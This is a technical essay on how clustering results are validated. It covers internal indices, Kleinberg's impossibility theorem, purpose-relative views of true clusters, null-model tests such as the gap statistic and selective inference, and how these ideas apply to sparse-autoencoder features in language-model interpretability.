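When $k$ must be chosen, the Calinski-Harabasz index also depends on the divisors in its formula, which the k-means objective lacks. These divisors work reasonably well, but the index's similarity to the k-means objective gives it no special advantage. Simpson and colleagues found that it ranked seventh of the 26 indices on partitions from k-means, behind the silhouette, point-biserial and CDbw among others.

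### The reply that indices only rank candidates

A defender can answer that hardly anyone searches through all partitions. In practice an algorithm proposes a few, and the index helps to choose among them, so a high score for an absurd partition matters little if no algorithm would propose it. Gagolewski and colleagues concede that some of the indices may still be useful for choosing the number of groups. They object mainly to using the indices as objectives and as proof that one algorithm is better than another.

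The benchmark by Simpson and colleagues supports the reply, because the silhouette does well when used to compare sensible candidates and badly when maximised directly. But if an index works only on sensible candidates, a good score is evidence of a good clustering only if there is some other reason to think the candidates are sensible. That reason must come from the algorithm or from knowledge of the data.

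The protection also gets weaker as the list of candidates grows. A researcher who tries hundreds of combinations of algorithm, settings and preprocessing, and keeps the one with the highest score, is searching for a high score as Gagolewski and colleagues did deliberately, only more slowly. Standard methods can also produce degenerate candidates. Single linkage's typical partition of the 62 datasets had an inequality of 0.85, and Davies-Bouldin would be a poor guide to whether to accept it.

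### Labels that do not match clusters

A good clustering can also agree poorly with experts' labels because the labels don't match the clusters in the data. Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets* that many benchmarks come from classification, where the labels record what things are called rather than how they group. Images of buses and cars may share the label "vehicle" but form two clusters, while images of leopards and cheetahs have different labels but may form one. On such data, a perfect clustering and a bad one both get low external scores, so the benchmark can't be used to distinguish them.

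Some of Gagolewski and colleagues' datasets look like this. No method they tried scored an adjusted Rand index above 0.04 on a set of sonar recordings, or above 0.18 on a set of yeast proteins. But these two come from a repository of classification data that supplied only seven of the 62 datasets, and many of the others are drawings in two or three dimensions whose groups are easy to see. Mismatched labels can lower the averages a little, but they can't explain the lopsided groups. The objection doesn't apply to the benchmark by Simpson and colleagues, whose labels record which cloud each point came from, but that benchmark uses no real data.

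Jeon and colleagues propose to measure how well a dataset's labels match its clusters, and to keep only the datasets where the match is good. An internal index can score the labels as if they were a clustering, but the ordinary indices also respond to the number of points, dimensions and classes, as Calinski-Harabasz did with the sepsis patients. Jeon and colleagues therefore adjust the indices. For Calinski-Harabasz, they drop the factor that grows with the number of points, cancel the general growth of distances in high dimensions, rescale the result so that random labels score about 0 and the best possible labels 1, and average over all pairs of classes. They set the remaining free parameter using the judgments of 34 people who had looked at plots of two overlapping clouds and said whether they saw one cluster or more.

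In tests on artificial data, removing the dependence on sample size cut unwanted variation in scores between samples of different sizes by about 70 per cent. The full set of adjustments did not help every index, and the adjusted silhouette was less consistent than the original. Overall, Jeon and colleagues report that the adjusted indices assess labels more accurately than the ordinary ones, within and across datasets.

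Selecting benchmark datasets by adjusted internal indices is useful for comparing clustering algorithms, but it is circular as a test of whether internal indices can be trusted. An adjusted Calinski-Harabasz index is high when the labels form compact, separated groups. A benchmark selected this way will contain few rings or spirals, even those with flawless labels, so the ordinary Calinski-Harabasz index will do well on it. Jeon and colleagues' check of their adjusted indices has a related limit. They have no true clusters for their 96 real datasets, so they measure how good a dataset's labels are by the best external score that any of nine clustering algorithms reaches on it. Labels that follow a real grouping would count as bad if all nine algorithms missed that grouping.

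### Repairing the silhouette

Other researchers accept that the indices have faults and try to fix them. *Composite Silhouette* (Semoglou, Likas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) starts from the two ways of averaging the silhouette. The usual average over all points lets large groups dominate, so a small group can be badly separated without much effect on the score. Averaging within each group first gives every group the same weight, but then a few stray points can count as much as thousands of others. In medicine, the researcher may be looking for a rare kind of patient, while in marketing the large groups usually matter most. For topics in a collection of documents, it is often unclear which average to use.

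Their answer is to let the data decide. They draw many random subsamples, cluster each one, and compute both averages. Write $S_m$ for the average over points, $S_M$ for the average over groups, and $\Delta = S_m - S_M$. The score of a subsample is

$$\frac{S_m + S_M}{2} + \frac{\Delta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\Delta_{\max}}\right),$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest difference, ignoring sign, in any subsample for that $k$. The function $\tanh$ runs smoothly from −1 to 1. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to $\Delta_{\max}$ to avoid dividing by zero.) The composite silhouette is the mean of these scores over all subsamples, and the user picks the $k$ for which it is highest.

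The second term is never negative, because $\Delta$ and its $\tanh$ always have the same sign. The score therefore starts at the midpoint and moves towards the higher average. It is hard to see why the higher average should be more trustworthy. Suppose 90 points have an average silhouette of 0.6, and the other 10 form a small, badly separated group with an average of 0.1. The average over points is 0.55 and the average over groups is 0.35. If the difference is about the same in every subsample, the composite is 0.53, so the small group has little effect on the score. Now suppose 98 points form a loose group with a silhouette of 0.3 and a stray pair has a silhouette of 0.95. The averages are 0.31 and 0.63, and the composite is 0.59. In both cases the composite is closer to the average that hides the problem. Subsampling gives some protection in the second case, because a subsample will often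 omit one or both of the stray points.

Semoglou and colleagues nevertheless report that the composite recovers the known number of groups more accurately than either average alone, and has the best overall record among the indices they compared on artificial and real data. The examples are plausible, so the result probably depends on how often such partitions appear among the candidates, and a sensible algorithm will keep them rare. Simpson and colleagues warn that papers introducing a new index tend to focus on the cases where it is strong. Their own benchmark covers 26 older indices but not this one.

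## The view that no clustering is right apart from a purpose

The composite silhouette uses the data to determine how much a small, badly separated group should count. Some statisticians and computer scientists think the data can't determine this. Whether a rare kind of patient matters more than a thousand ordinary ones depends on why the doctor is clustering patients, and the measurements don't contain that reason. On this view, we should expect indices to disagree about the six points, since nobody has said what the groups are for.

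Discussions of this view often start from *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002), which lists three simple properties that a clustering method ought to have and proves that no method can have all three. The theorem supports the view less than its name suggests, and the better arguments came later.

### Three properties that cannot go together

In Kleinberg's setting, a clustering method receives the distances between the points and returns a partition. Nobody tells it how many groups to make.

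The first property, scale invariance, means that multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the partition unchanged. The groups should not depend on whether distances are measured in miles or kilometres. Richness means that the method can return every possible partition, given suitable distances, so a method that always makes three groups lacks it.

The third property is consistency. If some distances between points in the same group shrink, some distances between points in different groups grow, and the rest stay unchanged, the method must return the same partition, since these changes seem only to confirm it.

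Any two of the three are compatible. Kleinberg showed this with single linkage, by varying the rule for when it stops merging groups. On the points 0, 1, 4, 5, 20 and 21, each of these rules gives three pairs:

- Stop at three groups. This rule lacks richness.
- Stop when the closest groups are more than 2 apart. This rule lacks scale invariance. In units a tenth the size, the smallest distance is 10, so every point stays alone.
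- Stop when the closest groups are further apart than a tenth of the largest distance. The limit is 2.1. Move the right-hand pair out to 40 and 41, and it rises to 4.1, so the two pairs on the left merge. The only distances that changed were between groups, and they all grew, so this rule lacks consistency.

Choosing the partition with the best silhouette also violates consistency. Moving the right-hand pair from 10 and 11 out to 20 and 21 changed the best-scoring partition from three groups to two.

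The proof shows that a method satisfying scale invariance and consistency can never return both a partition and a refinement of it (a partition that splits some of its groups further). Suppose a method could return {0,1,4,5}, {20,21} for some distances and its refinement {0,1}, {4,5}, {20,21} for others. In the distances that produce the refinement, say the smallest distance within a group is 1 and the largest between groups is 10. By consistency, the method must also return the refinement whenever all distances within its groups are at most 1 and all distances between them are at least 10. Suppose the coarser partition has the same two limits.

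Now suppose the distance within each pair is 0.01, the distance between the two left-hand pairs is 1, and the distance from the right-hand pair to everything else is 100. No distance within the two groups of the coarser partition exceeds 1, and every distance between them is 100, so the method returns two groups. Multiplying every distance by ten gives 0.1, 10 and 1,000. No distance within the three pairs then exceeds 1, and none between them is below 10, so the method returns three groups. But only the scale has changed, so scale invariance requires the same answer both times. Other limits lead to the same contradiction, because one can always choose the three distances far enough apart. Richness requires the method to be able to return all partitions, including these two, so no method has all three properties.

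### Why the theorem does not settle the matter

Consistency is a stronger requirement than it seems. Suppose a method puts the points 0, 2, 4 and 6 in one group, and another group lies far to the right. Move the four points to 0, 0.1, 2.1 and 2.2. No distance within the group has grown, and no distance to the other group has shrunk. The four points now form two tight pairs, and the gap between the pairs is twenty times the distance within each, yet a consistent method must still keep all four together. *Clustering Redemption* makes the same objection and notes that it applies even if the original groups were very clear.

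Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, avoid the problem by applying the properties to scores instead of methods. Scale invariance then means that multiplying all distances by the same factor leaves a partition's score unchanged. Richness means that every partition gets the best score for some set of distances, except the two trivial ones (all points together, or each alone). Consistency means that tightening a partition's groups and moving them apart never worsens its score. Another partition's score may still improve more and overtake it, as happened with the silhouette on the six points. When the right-hand pair moved out, both partitions scored higher, in keeping with consistency, but the partition into two groups gained more and overtook the partition into three.

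Ackerman and Ben-David prove that the new requirements are compatible by giving a score that meets them all, the relative margin. The calculation starts with one point from each group as its representative. For every other point, the distance to the nearest representative is divided by the distance to the second nearest, and these ratios are averaged. The relative margin is the lowest average that any choice of representatives gives, and lower is better. Multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the ratios unchanged. Any partition can be made the best by setting all distances within its groups to 1 and all others to 10.

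The idea of a good clustering is therefore not self-contradictory, and Kleinberg's theorem is no reason to give up on internal indices. But many scores meet the requirements. Ackerman and Ben-David give two more. The weakest link takes the longest step needed to get from one member of a group to another by way of other members, and divides it by the shortest distance between groups. The additive margin resembles the relative margin but subtracts the two distances instead of dividing them, and then divides the average by the average distance within groups. The three scores for the six points are:

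| Score | Better when | {0,1,4,5}, {20,21} | {0,1}, {4,5}, {20,21} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative margin | lower | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Weakest link | lower | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Additive margin | higher | 5.5 | 7.3 |

The partition into two groups scores better on the relative margin and the weakest link, and the partition into three scores better on the additive margin. All three scores meet the requirements, so the requirements can't be used to choose between the partitions. Ackerman and Ben-David admit that they have no definition of a reasonable score and can show only that a variety of natural ones meet the requirements.

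The requirements do exclude the k-means error, which depends on the scale of the data. Dividing the total spread of the data by that error removes this dependence, but each further split of a group improves the score, so no coarse partition can score best and the ratio fails the richness requirement. Explained variance is one minus the inverse of this ratio, so it fails for the same reason.

A hierarchy contains partitions at several levels of detail, so it can include both the group of four left-hand points and the two pairs within it. The conflict in Kleinberg's proof therefore need not arise, and *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026) proves that some hierarchical methods have all three properties. There are uncountably many such methods, and many are incompatible with one another, so the three properties alone do not determine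 which one to use.

The statistician Christian Hennig doubts that axioms can pick out good clustering methods. In *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015), he points to a list of axioms from 1971 that only single linkage satisfied. Single linkage is notorious for joining distant points through chains of intermediate ones, so he takes this as evidence against the axioms. He adds that when a widely used method has violated an axiom, people have questioned the axiom, and the method has never lost its reputation.

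### Judging a clustering by its use

*Clustering: Science or Art?* (von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon, 2012) argues that nobody can evaluate a clustering without knowing why the user made it and what they want to do with it. An earlier version (Guyon, von Luxburg and Williamson, 2009) contrasts two uses of clustering.

A music service may group its songs to shrink its data before computing recommendations. It can try several clusterings and keep the one that leads to the best recommendations. The groups don't have to mean anything, and a new sample of songs can produce completely different groups, as long as the recommendations stay good.

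A medical researcher looking for unknown subtypes of a disease needs groups that would turn up again in other patients, because following up groups that arose by chance in one sample wastes time. So the informal, exploratory use of clustering has to meet the stricter statistical standard, and it is also harder to evaluate. Guyon and colleagues know of no attempt to measure whether clustering helps people explore data. Such a study would have to judge which hypotheses are interesting and would need some kind of "placebo clustering" for comparison.

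Guyon and colleagues reject internal indices as general measures of quality because, for any score that favours one algorithm over another, someone can invent a score that reverses the ranking. The relative and additive margins are a small example of this, with partitions instead of algorithms. Guyon and colleagues also share Jeon and colleagues' objection to benchmarks with class labels, and they accept artificial data only as a test of statistical performance under particular assumptions.

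These arguments count against a score meant for all purposes, but not against one meant for a stated purpose. In the benchmark by Simpson and colleagues, the silhouette was much better than Dunn's index at ranking partitions of roundish clouds. That result is useful to someone who needs compact groups, but not to someone who needs groups divided by gaps, whatever their shape.

Usefulness is not always enough either. Guyon and colleagues imagine an epidemiologist who clusters patients with the same symptoms. The patients may share an inherited mutation, a vitamin deficiency, or an infection they caught from one another. The same groups might summarise the records equally well in all three cases. But a mutation calls for tracing ancestry, a deficiency for a change of diet, and an infection for preventing contagion, so anyone who wants to act on the groups needs to know how they came about.

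### Finding groups and making groups

Hennig calls an aim realist if the researcher wants to discover groups that exist, and constructive if the researcher wants to divide the data for practical reasons, whether or not the groups differ in any deeper way. A biologist delimiting species has a realist aim, while an archivist choosing one typical image from each group to show users has a constructive one.

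Even when the aim is to find real categories, the data alone don't determine the right clustering. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2018) uses species as an example. Biologists often define a species by interbreeding, but they usually have genetic data and no records of who breeds with whom, so they must work out what interbreeding would look like in the genes. Geographically separated populations of one species may differ more than one would naively expect, so a method such as k-means, which penalises large distances within groups, is a poor choice. Data may also contain clusters at the level of the subspecies, the species and the family, and the biologist has to know which level is the right one.

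A real distinction need not produce a cluster. If men and women answer an attitude survey in much the same way, no method will recover the two sexes from the answers. In other cases, several groupings could each be considered real. Marx defined social classes by ownership of the means of production, while others have used occupation, education or wealth. A researcher who chooses the variables for a study of class therefore largely determines the classes it finds. Some would say that a society has inequality but no sharply divided classes, and that classes are just a convenient way to describe the inequality. Hennig accepts that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of aim here.

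In *Onset of a conceptual outline map*, Van Mechelen, Hennig and Kiers (2023) make the same distinction, between "finding" and "constructing" groups. They add that someone who wants to find groups needs more than a clustering. They also need a convincing link to subject knowledge and, in most cases, validation on data.

### True clusters, once the aim is stated

Hennig still thinks that researchers can define true clusters precisely once they have said what they want from a clustering, and he discusses three ways to do it.

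One can define the true clusters from the data alone. If the aim is to replace every point by the centre of its group with the least squared error, the partition that minimises the k-means error is the true one by definition, though an algorithm may fail to find it. But this definition covers only the items in the data, and most researchers want to draw conclusions about items they have not measured.

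Researchers can also judge a clustering against outside information, such as known classes. This helps them compare methods, but a new dataset has no known classes, and the classes in an old dataset may be nothing like the groups in the new one.

The third way is to assume the data come from a probability model and define the clusters within it. Hennig's example is a mixture of five Gaussian distributions in a plane. Two of them have the same centre but different spreads, so the mixture has five components but only four peaks. Two of the peaks have no deep valley between them, so at a suitable density cutoff there are three dense regions. K-means with five groups divides the plane differently from either. All these divisions follow from the distribution itself, so a researcher with unlimited data would still have to choose among them. Components suit a researcher looking for separate causes,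 dense regions suit one looking for groups with gaps between them, and the k-means division suits one who wants to represent the points by centres.

This example seems the best argument for the view, because the uncertainty remains even when everything about the distribution is known. The disagreement over six points might have come from having so few of them.

No real dataset follows a probability model exactly. When data come from an exact Gaussian mixture, some statistical criteria select the right number of components as the sample grows. If the data deviate slightly from one, the same criteria select more and more components, because each extra component improves the fit a little. Hennig therefore says that formulas for choosing the number of groups define the best number instead of estimating a true one.

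For the six points, a stated aim can be enough to determine the right grouping. Suppose they are houses along a road, at kilometres 0, 1, 4, 5, 20 and 21. A bus company needs three groups if it wants as few stops as possible, each at a house, with nobody living more than a kilometre from a stop. A historian who assigns houses to separate settlements when at least ten kilometres of empty land lie between them will find two groups.

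### Matching the indices to the aim

Most aims combine several requirements. Hennig (2017), in *Cluster validation by measurement of clustering characteristics relevant to the user*, proposed measuring each requirement separately and then combining the results. Akhanli and Hennig (2020), in *Comparing clusterings and numbers of clusters*, developed the method further.

1. The researcher lists the properties that the groups should have and picks an index for each. For a study of bee species, Hennig chose the average distance within groups, the widest gap inside a group, the separation between groups, and the correlation between the bees' genetic distances and their division into groups. A gap inside a species would suggest that its parts do not exchange genes. Equal group sizes did not matter, so he left them out. (His measure of separation uses only the tenth of each group that lies closest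 to another group, which makes it less sensitive to single points than Dunn's index.)

2. Several algorithms cluster the data, each for a range of values of $k$.

3. A program also generates many random clusterings of the same data. It picks $k$ points at random as starting points and assigns the others by one of four rules, for example to the nearest starting point. Assigning points purely at random would be useless, since almost any algorithm would beat the result.

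4. The program computes every index for all the clusterings, random and real, and changes signs where necessary so that higher is always better. If an index has the value $I(C)$ for clustering $C$, and its mean and standard deviation over all the clusterings are $m$ and $s$, its calibrated value is
$$Z(C) = \frac{I(C) - m}{s}.$$

5. The researcher gives each index a weight and compares the clusterings by the weighted average of their calibrated values.

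Without the fourth step, the weights would mean little. For chemical measurements of Italian wines, the sum of the raw index values depended almost entirely on the average distance within groups, because that index varied most. The mean and standard deviation can be computed from clusterings with the same $k$ or from all values of $k$ together. Using the same $k$ corrects for an index's tendency to rise or fall with $k$.

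For users who can't choose the weights, Akhanli and Hennig offer two ready-made combinations. One stresses homogeneity and combines the average distance within groups, the correlation with distances, and a measure of stability. The other stresses separation and combines the separation index, the widest gap and the same measure of stability. They generated 50 datasets of each of six kinds and measured how well the clustering that each index chose agreed with the known groups, by the adjusted Rand index:

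| Data | Homogeneity | Separation | Silhouette | Dunn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three compact groups | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Four round groups, ten dimensions | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Mixed shapes with outliers | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Two long groups | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two rings | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Two crescents | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

A user who always picked the better of the two combinations would average 0.95, while one who always picked the worse would average 0.71, about the same as the silhouette. The method therefore works well if the user knows what sort of group to expect. But Dunn's index alone averages 0.88, almost as much as the separation combination (0.90), so for these data the more elaborate calculation is little better than a well-chosen old index.

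Two features of the study make its results look better than they are. For each kind of data, Akhanli and Hennig used the algorithm that came closest to the known groups, which nobody could do without labels. They also chose the two combinations after trying many others on their data, and they warn of possible selection bias.

Their most instructive example, which has no known groups, uses the results of the five largest parties in the 299 constituencies of the 2005 German election. The homogeneity combination chose four groups. One contained eastern Germany and the Saarland, where the Left party was strong, and the others divided the rest of the west into Social Democratic strongholds, Christian Democratic strongholds and a group in between. The separation combination chose six groups. Two were essentially the same east and west, with the west undivided, and the other four were single constituencies.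 Three were Berlin constituencies where the Greens did unusually well. The fourth was in Dresden, where a candidate's death had delayed the vote by two weeks and some Christian Democratic supporters apparently voted tactically for the Liberals.

A newspaper summarising the election can use the four groups, while someone looking for places where something unusual happened will learn more from the six. It would be odd to insist that one of the two groupings must be wrong.

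### Whether anything goes

A researcher who chooses the requirements, the weights and the calibration may seem able to get any result, and the wine data show that this worry is reasonable. When calibrated over all values of $k$ together, the homogeneity combination ranked a partition into seven groups first, with an agreement of 0.22 with the three actual types of wine. When calibrated separately for each $k$, it ranked a partition into three groups first, with an agreement of 0.90. Akhanli and Hennig argue that a user could have seen the need for separate calibration without the labels, because under joint calibration hardly any clustering did much better than the random ones. But the user would have seen this only after looking at the results.

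Hennig argues that users of so-called objective indices still have to decide which index to trust. In his view, clustering is scientific when researchers are open about such choices, even if they don't agree on one answer. He says they should give reasons for their requirements and, where possible, fix them before seeing the results. If they change their minds because of the data, they should normally confirm the new clustering on data that played no part in the change.

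He also distinguishes choosing a question from choosing its answer. He borrows the philosopher Hasok Chang's idea that reality is whatever is not subject to one's will. A researcher can choose to look for groups with wide gaps between them, but cannot control whether the data contain any. Van Mechelen and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that the user's aims are indispensable and that these aims can bias an analysis, and they offer no general way to use the aims while avoiding the bias.

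Hennig's answer seems sufficient for constructive aims. The bus company's requirement is not arbitrary, because people have to walk to the stops, and anyone can check whether the groups meet it. For realist aims, the answer is incomplete. A biologist can state in advance that species should be genetically compact and separated, find such groups and report every step, and still be wrong about the species, because the score doesn't measure whether the groups interbreed.

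### The categories a network itself uses

Sparse autoencoders can serve either a constructive or a realist aim. A company may want features that help it flag conversations about weapons, which is a constructive aim. Those features are good if the flags are accurate, even if the model's own computation divides up the subject differently. But if a researcher finds no active feature for deception and concludes that the model is not deceiving anyone, the aim is realist. The conclusion holds only if the dictionary contains the categories the model uses.

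On Hennig's account, such a researcher must first say how the model's categories would show up in its activations. The usual answer is the superposition hypothesis. As long as it holds, it gives "true features" an exact meaning, just as a Gaussian mixture model does for "true clusters" in ordinary clustering. If it holds only roughly, the number of true features may be no better defined than the number of clusters in data that only roughly follow a Gaussian mixture. In that case, a better fit from a larger dictionary would not show that the extra features exist.

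Explained variance measures how well an SAE achieves a constructive aim, rebuilding each activation from a few numbers. Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial activations showed that SAEs can do this equally well but differ greatly in how well they achieve the realist aim of finding the true directions.

Stating the aim also achieves less here than it did for the German election. Two groupings of constituencies could both be acceptable because no one claimed that the constituencies themselves used either. But a network's later layers respond to some differences between activations and not to others, whatever the researcher's interests. A claim about the network's own categories can therefore be false even if the researcher chose the requirements openly and the features meet all of them.

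More than one clustering may still be correct. A network might use one set of distinctions to predict grammar and another to refuse a request, much as a population can be divided by occupation or by wealth. The researcher then has to say which task the categories are meant to explain and find evidence that the network uses them for that task, for example by changing a feature and seeing whether the output changes.

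## The view that clusters must be compared with data that have none

A researcher with a clear purpose still needs to know what score to expect from data that have no clusters. For example, if a large number of points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, k-means set to find two groups will split the line in the middle.

Consider a point $x$ in the left half. A share $x/0.5$ of its group lies to its left, at an average distance of $x/2$. The rest lies to its right, at an average distance of $(0.5-x)/2$. The other group is centred on 0.75. The two distances in the silhouette are therefore

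$$a(x) = x^2 + (0.5-x)^2, \qquad b(x) = 0.75 - x.$$

A point at 0.25 has $a = 0.125$ and $b = 0.5$, so its silhouette is 0.75. Only the points beside the cut do badly. The average over the left half, and by symmetry over the whole line, is

$$2\int_0^{0.5}\left(1-\frac{a(x)}{b(x)}\right)dx = 2 - \tfrac{5}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.63.$$

Many users judge silhouettes by a scale from Kaufman and Rousseeuw's 1990 textbook *Finding Groups in Data*. An average above 0.70 indicates strong structure, 0.51 to 0.70 reasonable structure, 0.26 to 0.50 weak structure that may be artificial, and anything lower no substantial structure. The evenly filled line is rated as having reasonable structure, although it has no clusters. It keeps that rating when it is divided into more groups, since the average is 0.59 for three equal groups and 0.57 for four, and levels off near 0.52.

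In many dimensions the same scale is far too strict. Two round clouds in 100 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 6 apart, hardly overlap. Their average silhouette is about 0.08, because random differences in the other 99 directions put every point far from every other. A single cloud of this kind, cut in half through its centre, would score about 0.006. So 0.08 is an excellent score here, even though 0.63 is no evidence of clusters in another setting.

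Many statisticians conclude that a score means little until one compares it with the score the same procedure gives on data built to lack the structure in question, known as a null model.

### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set via the gap statistic*, turned this comparison into a way of choosing the number of groups. R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* describes a widely available version, which works like this:

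1. Cluster the data for every $k$ from 1 to some maximum, and record $W(k)$, the within-group sum of squares. (By default the R version adds up plain distances, for historical reasons. The original proposal used squares.)
2. Generate reference data with the same number of points, spread uniformly over a box that is as wide as the real data in each direction. The default box lines up with the directions in which the data vary most.
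3. Cluster the reference data with the same algorithm and record $W^*(k)$. Repeat this $B$ times, with $B$ at 100 or, for steadier results, 500.
4. Compute the gap, $$\text{Gap}(k) = \text{average of } \log W^*(k) \; - \; \log W(k).$$
5. Choose the smallest $k$ for which $\text{Gap}(k) \geq \text{Gap}(k+1) - s_{k+1}$. Here $s_k$ is the standard deviation of the simulated values, multiplied by $\sqrt{1+1/B}$ to allow for the limited number of simulations.

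The logarithms make the gap depend on ratios, so the unit of measurement cancels out.

Suppose half of a large set of points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other half evenly between 9 and 10. The reference data then cover the whole range from 0 to 10. The table gives $W(k)$ divided by the number of points, for the best grouping at each $k$.

| $k$ | Data | Reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
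| 1 | 20.3 | 8.33 | −0.89 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 2.08 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.93 | 2.88 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.52 | 3.22 |

Going from one group to two divides the sum by 244 in the real data but by only 4 in the reference data. Going from two groups to four divides both sums by 4, so the gap is the same at four groups as at two. Once the algorithm has found the two stretches, splitting them further reduces the sum by no larger a factor than splitting an evenly filled line would, so the rule picks two groups.

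For the line from 0 to 1, the data and the reference are alike, so the gap is about zero for every $k$ and the rule picks one group. The silhouette and the other classical indices can't pick one group because they are undefined at $k=1$. A large sample from a single bell curve, reaching about three standard deviations either way, is also assigned one group, since its gap falls from 1.10 at $k=1$ to 0.72 at $k=2$. A bell curve is not uniform, so the null model is false in this case too, but the rule depends on whether the gap grows with $k$, not on whether it differs from zero.

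Tibshirani and colleagues reported that the gap statistic usually beat the other methods of the time in simulations. Analysts still have to choose a rule for getting the number of clusters from the gap values. In an example in R Documentation with eight made-up gap values and their standard errors, the available rules give three, five or six clusters.

### Testing groups on the data that made them

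A common shortcut is to cluster the items and then run an ordinary significance test on the difference between the clusters. Suppose k-means splits 100 points drawn from the evenly filled line into two groups. The group means are about 0.25 and 0.75, and the standard deviation within each group is about 0.144. The difference between the means is therefore about 0.5, which is 17 times its standard error of about 0.029. A test that rejects equality at about 2 standard errors will reject it here, even though the data have no clusters. With 400 points the ratio rises to 35, so collecting more data makes the false result look stronger.

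The test assumes that something other than the measurements decided who belongs to which group, as when a doctor assigns patients to two treatments at random. Here the algorithm put the low values in one group and the high values in the other, so a difference was certain before the test.

Clustering half of the points and testing the other half does not help either, because the researcher must still sort the new points into the two groups. Sorting them by the same measurement puts the low values in one group and the high values in the other, as before.

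Selective inference deals with the problem by changing the comparison. The ordinary test compares the observed difference with all the differences that could arise by chance. A selective test compares it only with those that could arise *and* would have led the algorithm to report these two groups. Gao, Bien and Witten worked this out for hierarchical clustering. Let $d$ be the observed distance between the two group means. Imagine sliding the two groups towards each other or apart along the line that joins their means, without changing anything else. At some distances the algorithm would still return the same two groups, and at others it would not. Call the set of distances at which it would $S$. The corrected p-value is

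$$p = P(\phi \geq d \mid \phi \in S),$$

where $\phi$ is the distance that chance alone would produce if the groups had the same true mean.

A simplified case shows the size of the correction. Suppose distances are measured in standard errors, and the algorithm reports two groups only when their means are at least 3 apart. If the observed distance is 3.2, an ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.0014. This p-value is too small because the researcher would never have tested a distance below 3. Chance alone produces a distance of 3 or more with probability 0.0027, so the corrected p-value is 0.0014 divided by 0.0027, or about 0.51, which is no evidence of a real difference. With an observed distance of 5, the corrected value would be 0.0002, so the corrected test can still detect a large difference.

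The calculation assumes normally distributed noise with a known spread. If the researcher estimates the spread from data that contain groups, the differences between the groups inflate the estimate, making the test less likely to detect those differences.

### Proposing cell types

These errors have their most direct consequences in biology. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the gene transcripts in each of many thousands of cells. Biologists cluster the cells, propose the clusters as cell types, and often support a new type with a list of genes whose activity differs between clusters. If they compute that list from the same cells they clustered, it has the same fault as the test on the line. Even when an algorithm has split one uniform population in two, the list will contain genes that distinguish the halves.

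Grabski, Street and Irizarry (2023), in *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data*, built a null model into the clustering. Their method starts at the top of a hierarchy, with all the cells in one group, and tests the first split. It fits a statistical model of a single population to the cells, including the random variation in the counts. It then simulates new cells from that model, clusters them, and records how well separated the halves are. If the real halves are no better separated than the simulated ones, the method keeps the cells together. Otherwise it accepts the split and repeats the procedure inside each half. The user sets the acceptable chance of making any false split, for example 5 per cent.

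This method resembles the gap statistic, but its null model is much more realistic for cells than points spread evenly over a box. The simulated cells have the gene correlations and noisy counts of a real population, so a split must be clearer than those features alone would produce. In published atlases of the human lung and the mouse cerebellar cortex, the method found several cases where the usual workflow had divided cells too finely. It can also check clusters proposed by another algorithm.

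### Networks that have learned nothing

The same question applies to the categories that researchers extract from neural networks. If a sparse autoencoder finds features that are easy to describe, would it also find such features in an untrained network?

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

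- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it stood before its first step of training;
- a model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn so that each set of weights kept its original mean and variance;
- the same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token when it enters the network;
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector each time a token occurred, so that the same word looked different every time.

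They used the fuzzing test to score descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. The trained and random versions were also closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control.

The features themselves suggest why. One SAE feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model is active on the word "trainers", whether it means coaches at a tennis club, running shoes or machines for practising medical tasks. Another, from a model with random weights, is active on "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. These features are easy to describe because each responds to a particular string of letters, but they don't reflect any understanding of what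 the text is about.

A random network can carry such features because a token always enters it as the same vector. If the input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$ with most of $z$ zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions, but the same few entries of $z$ are nonzero. Heap and colleagues also found signs that the nonlinear parts of a random network make its inputs somewhat sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

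The random network's activations reflect the word "trainers", which is in the text, so the SAE isn't exactly wrong. But a feature can be easy to describe without the model having learned the category. In clustering terms, the random network is a null model for learning but not for structure, because the text has structure of its own. Only the control removes the connection between words and activations, and SAEs clearly beat the control.

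Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separates trained networks from random ones. For each feature they took the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each token $t$, in the passages that activate it most, and computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

A feature's entropy is zero if it responds to a single token and high if it responds to many. Entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones in the trained model but stayed low in the random models. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature represents a learned category, because features in the control also had high entropy, and their descriptions failed. Only the trained models had features that both responded to many different words and had descriptions that worked. That combination is better evidence of a learned category than either measure alone, though it misses learned categories that depend on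 one word.

### SAEs with random parts

Instead of randomising the network, one can randomise the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on ordinary language models but stopped part of each SAE from learning. They made three kinds:

- In a *frozen decoder*, the directions $d_j$ stay at their random starting values. The SAE learns only when to use each one.
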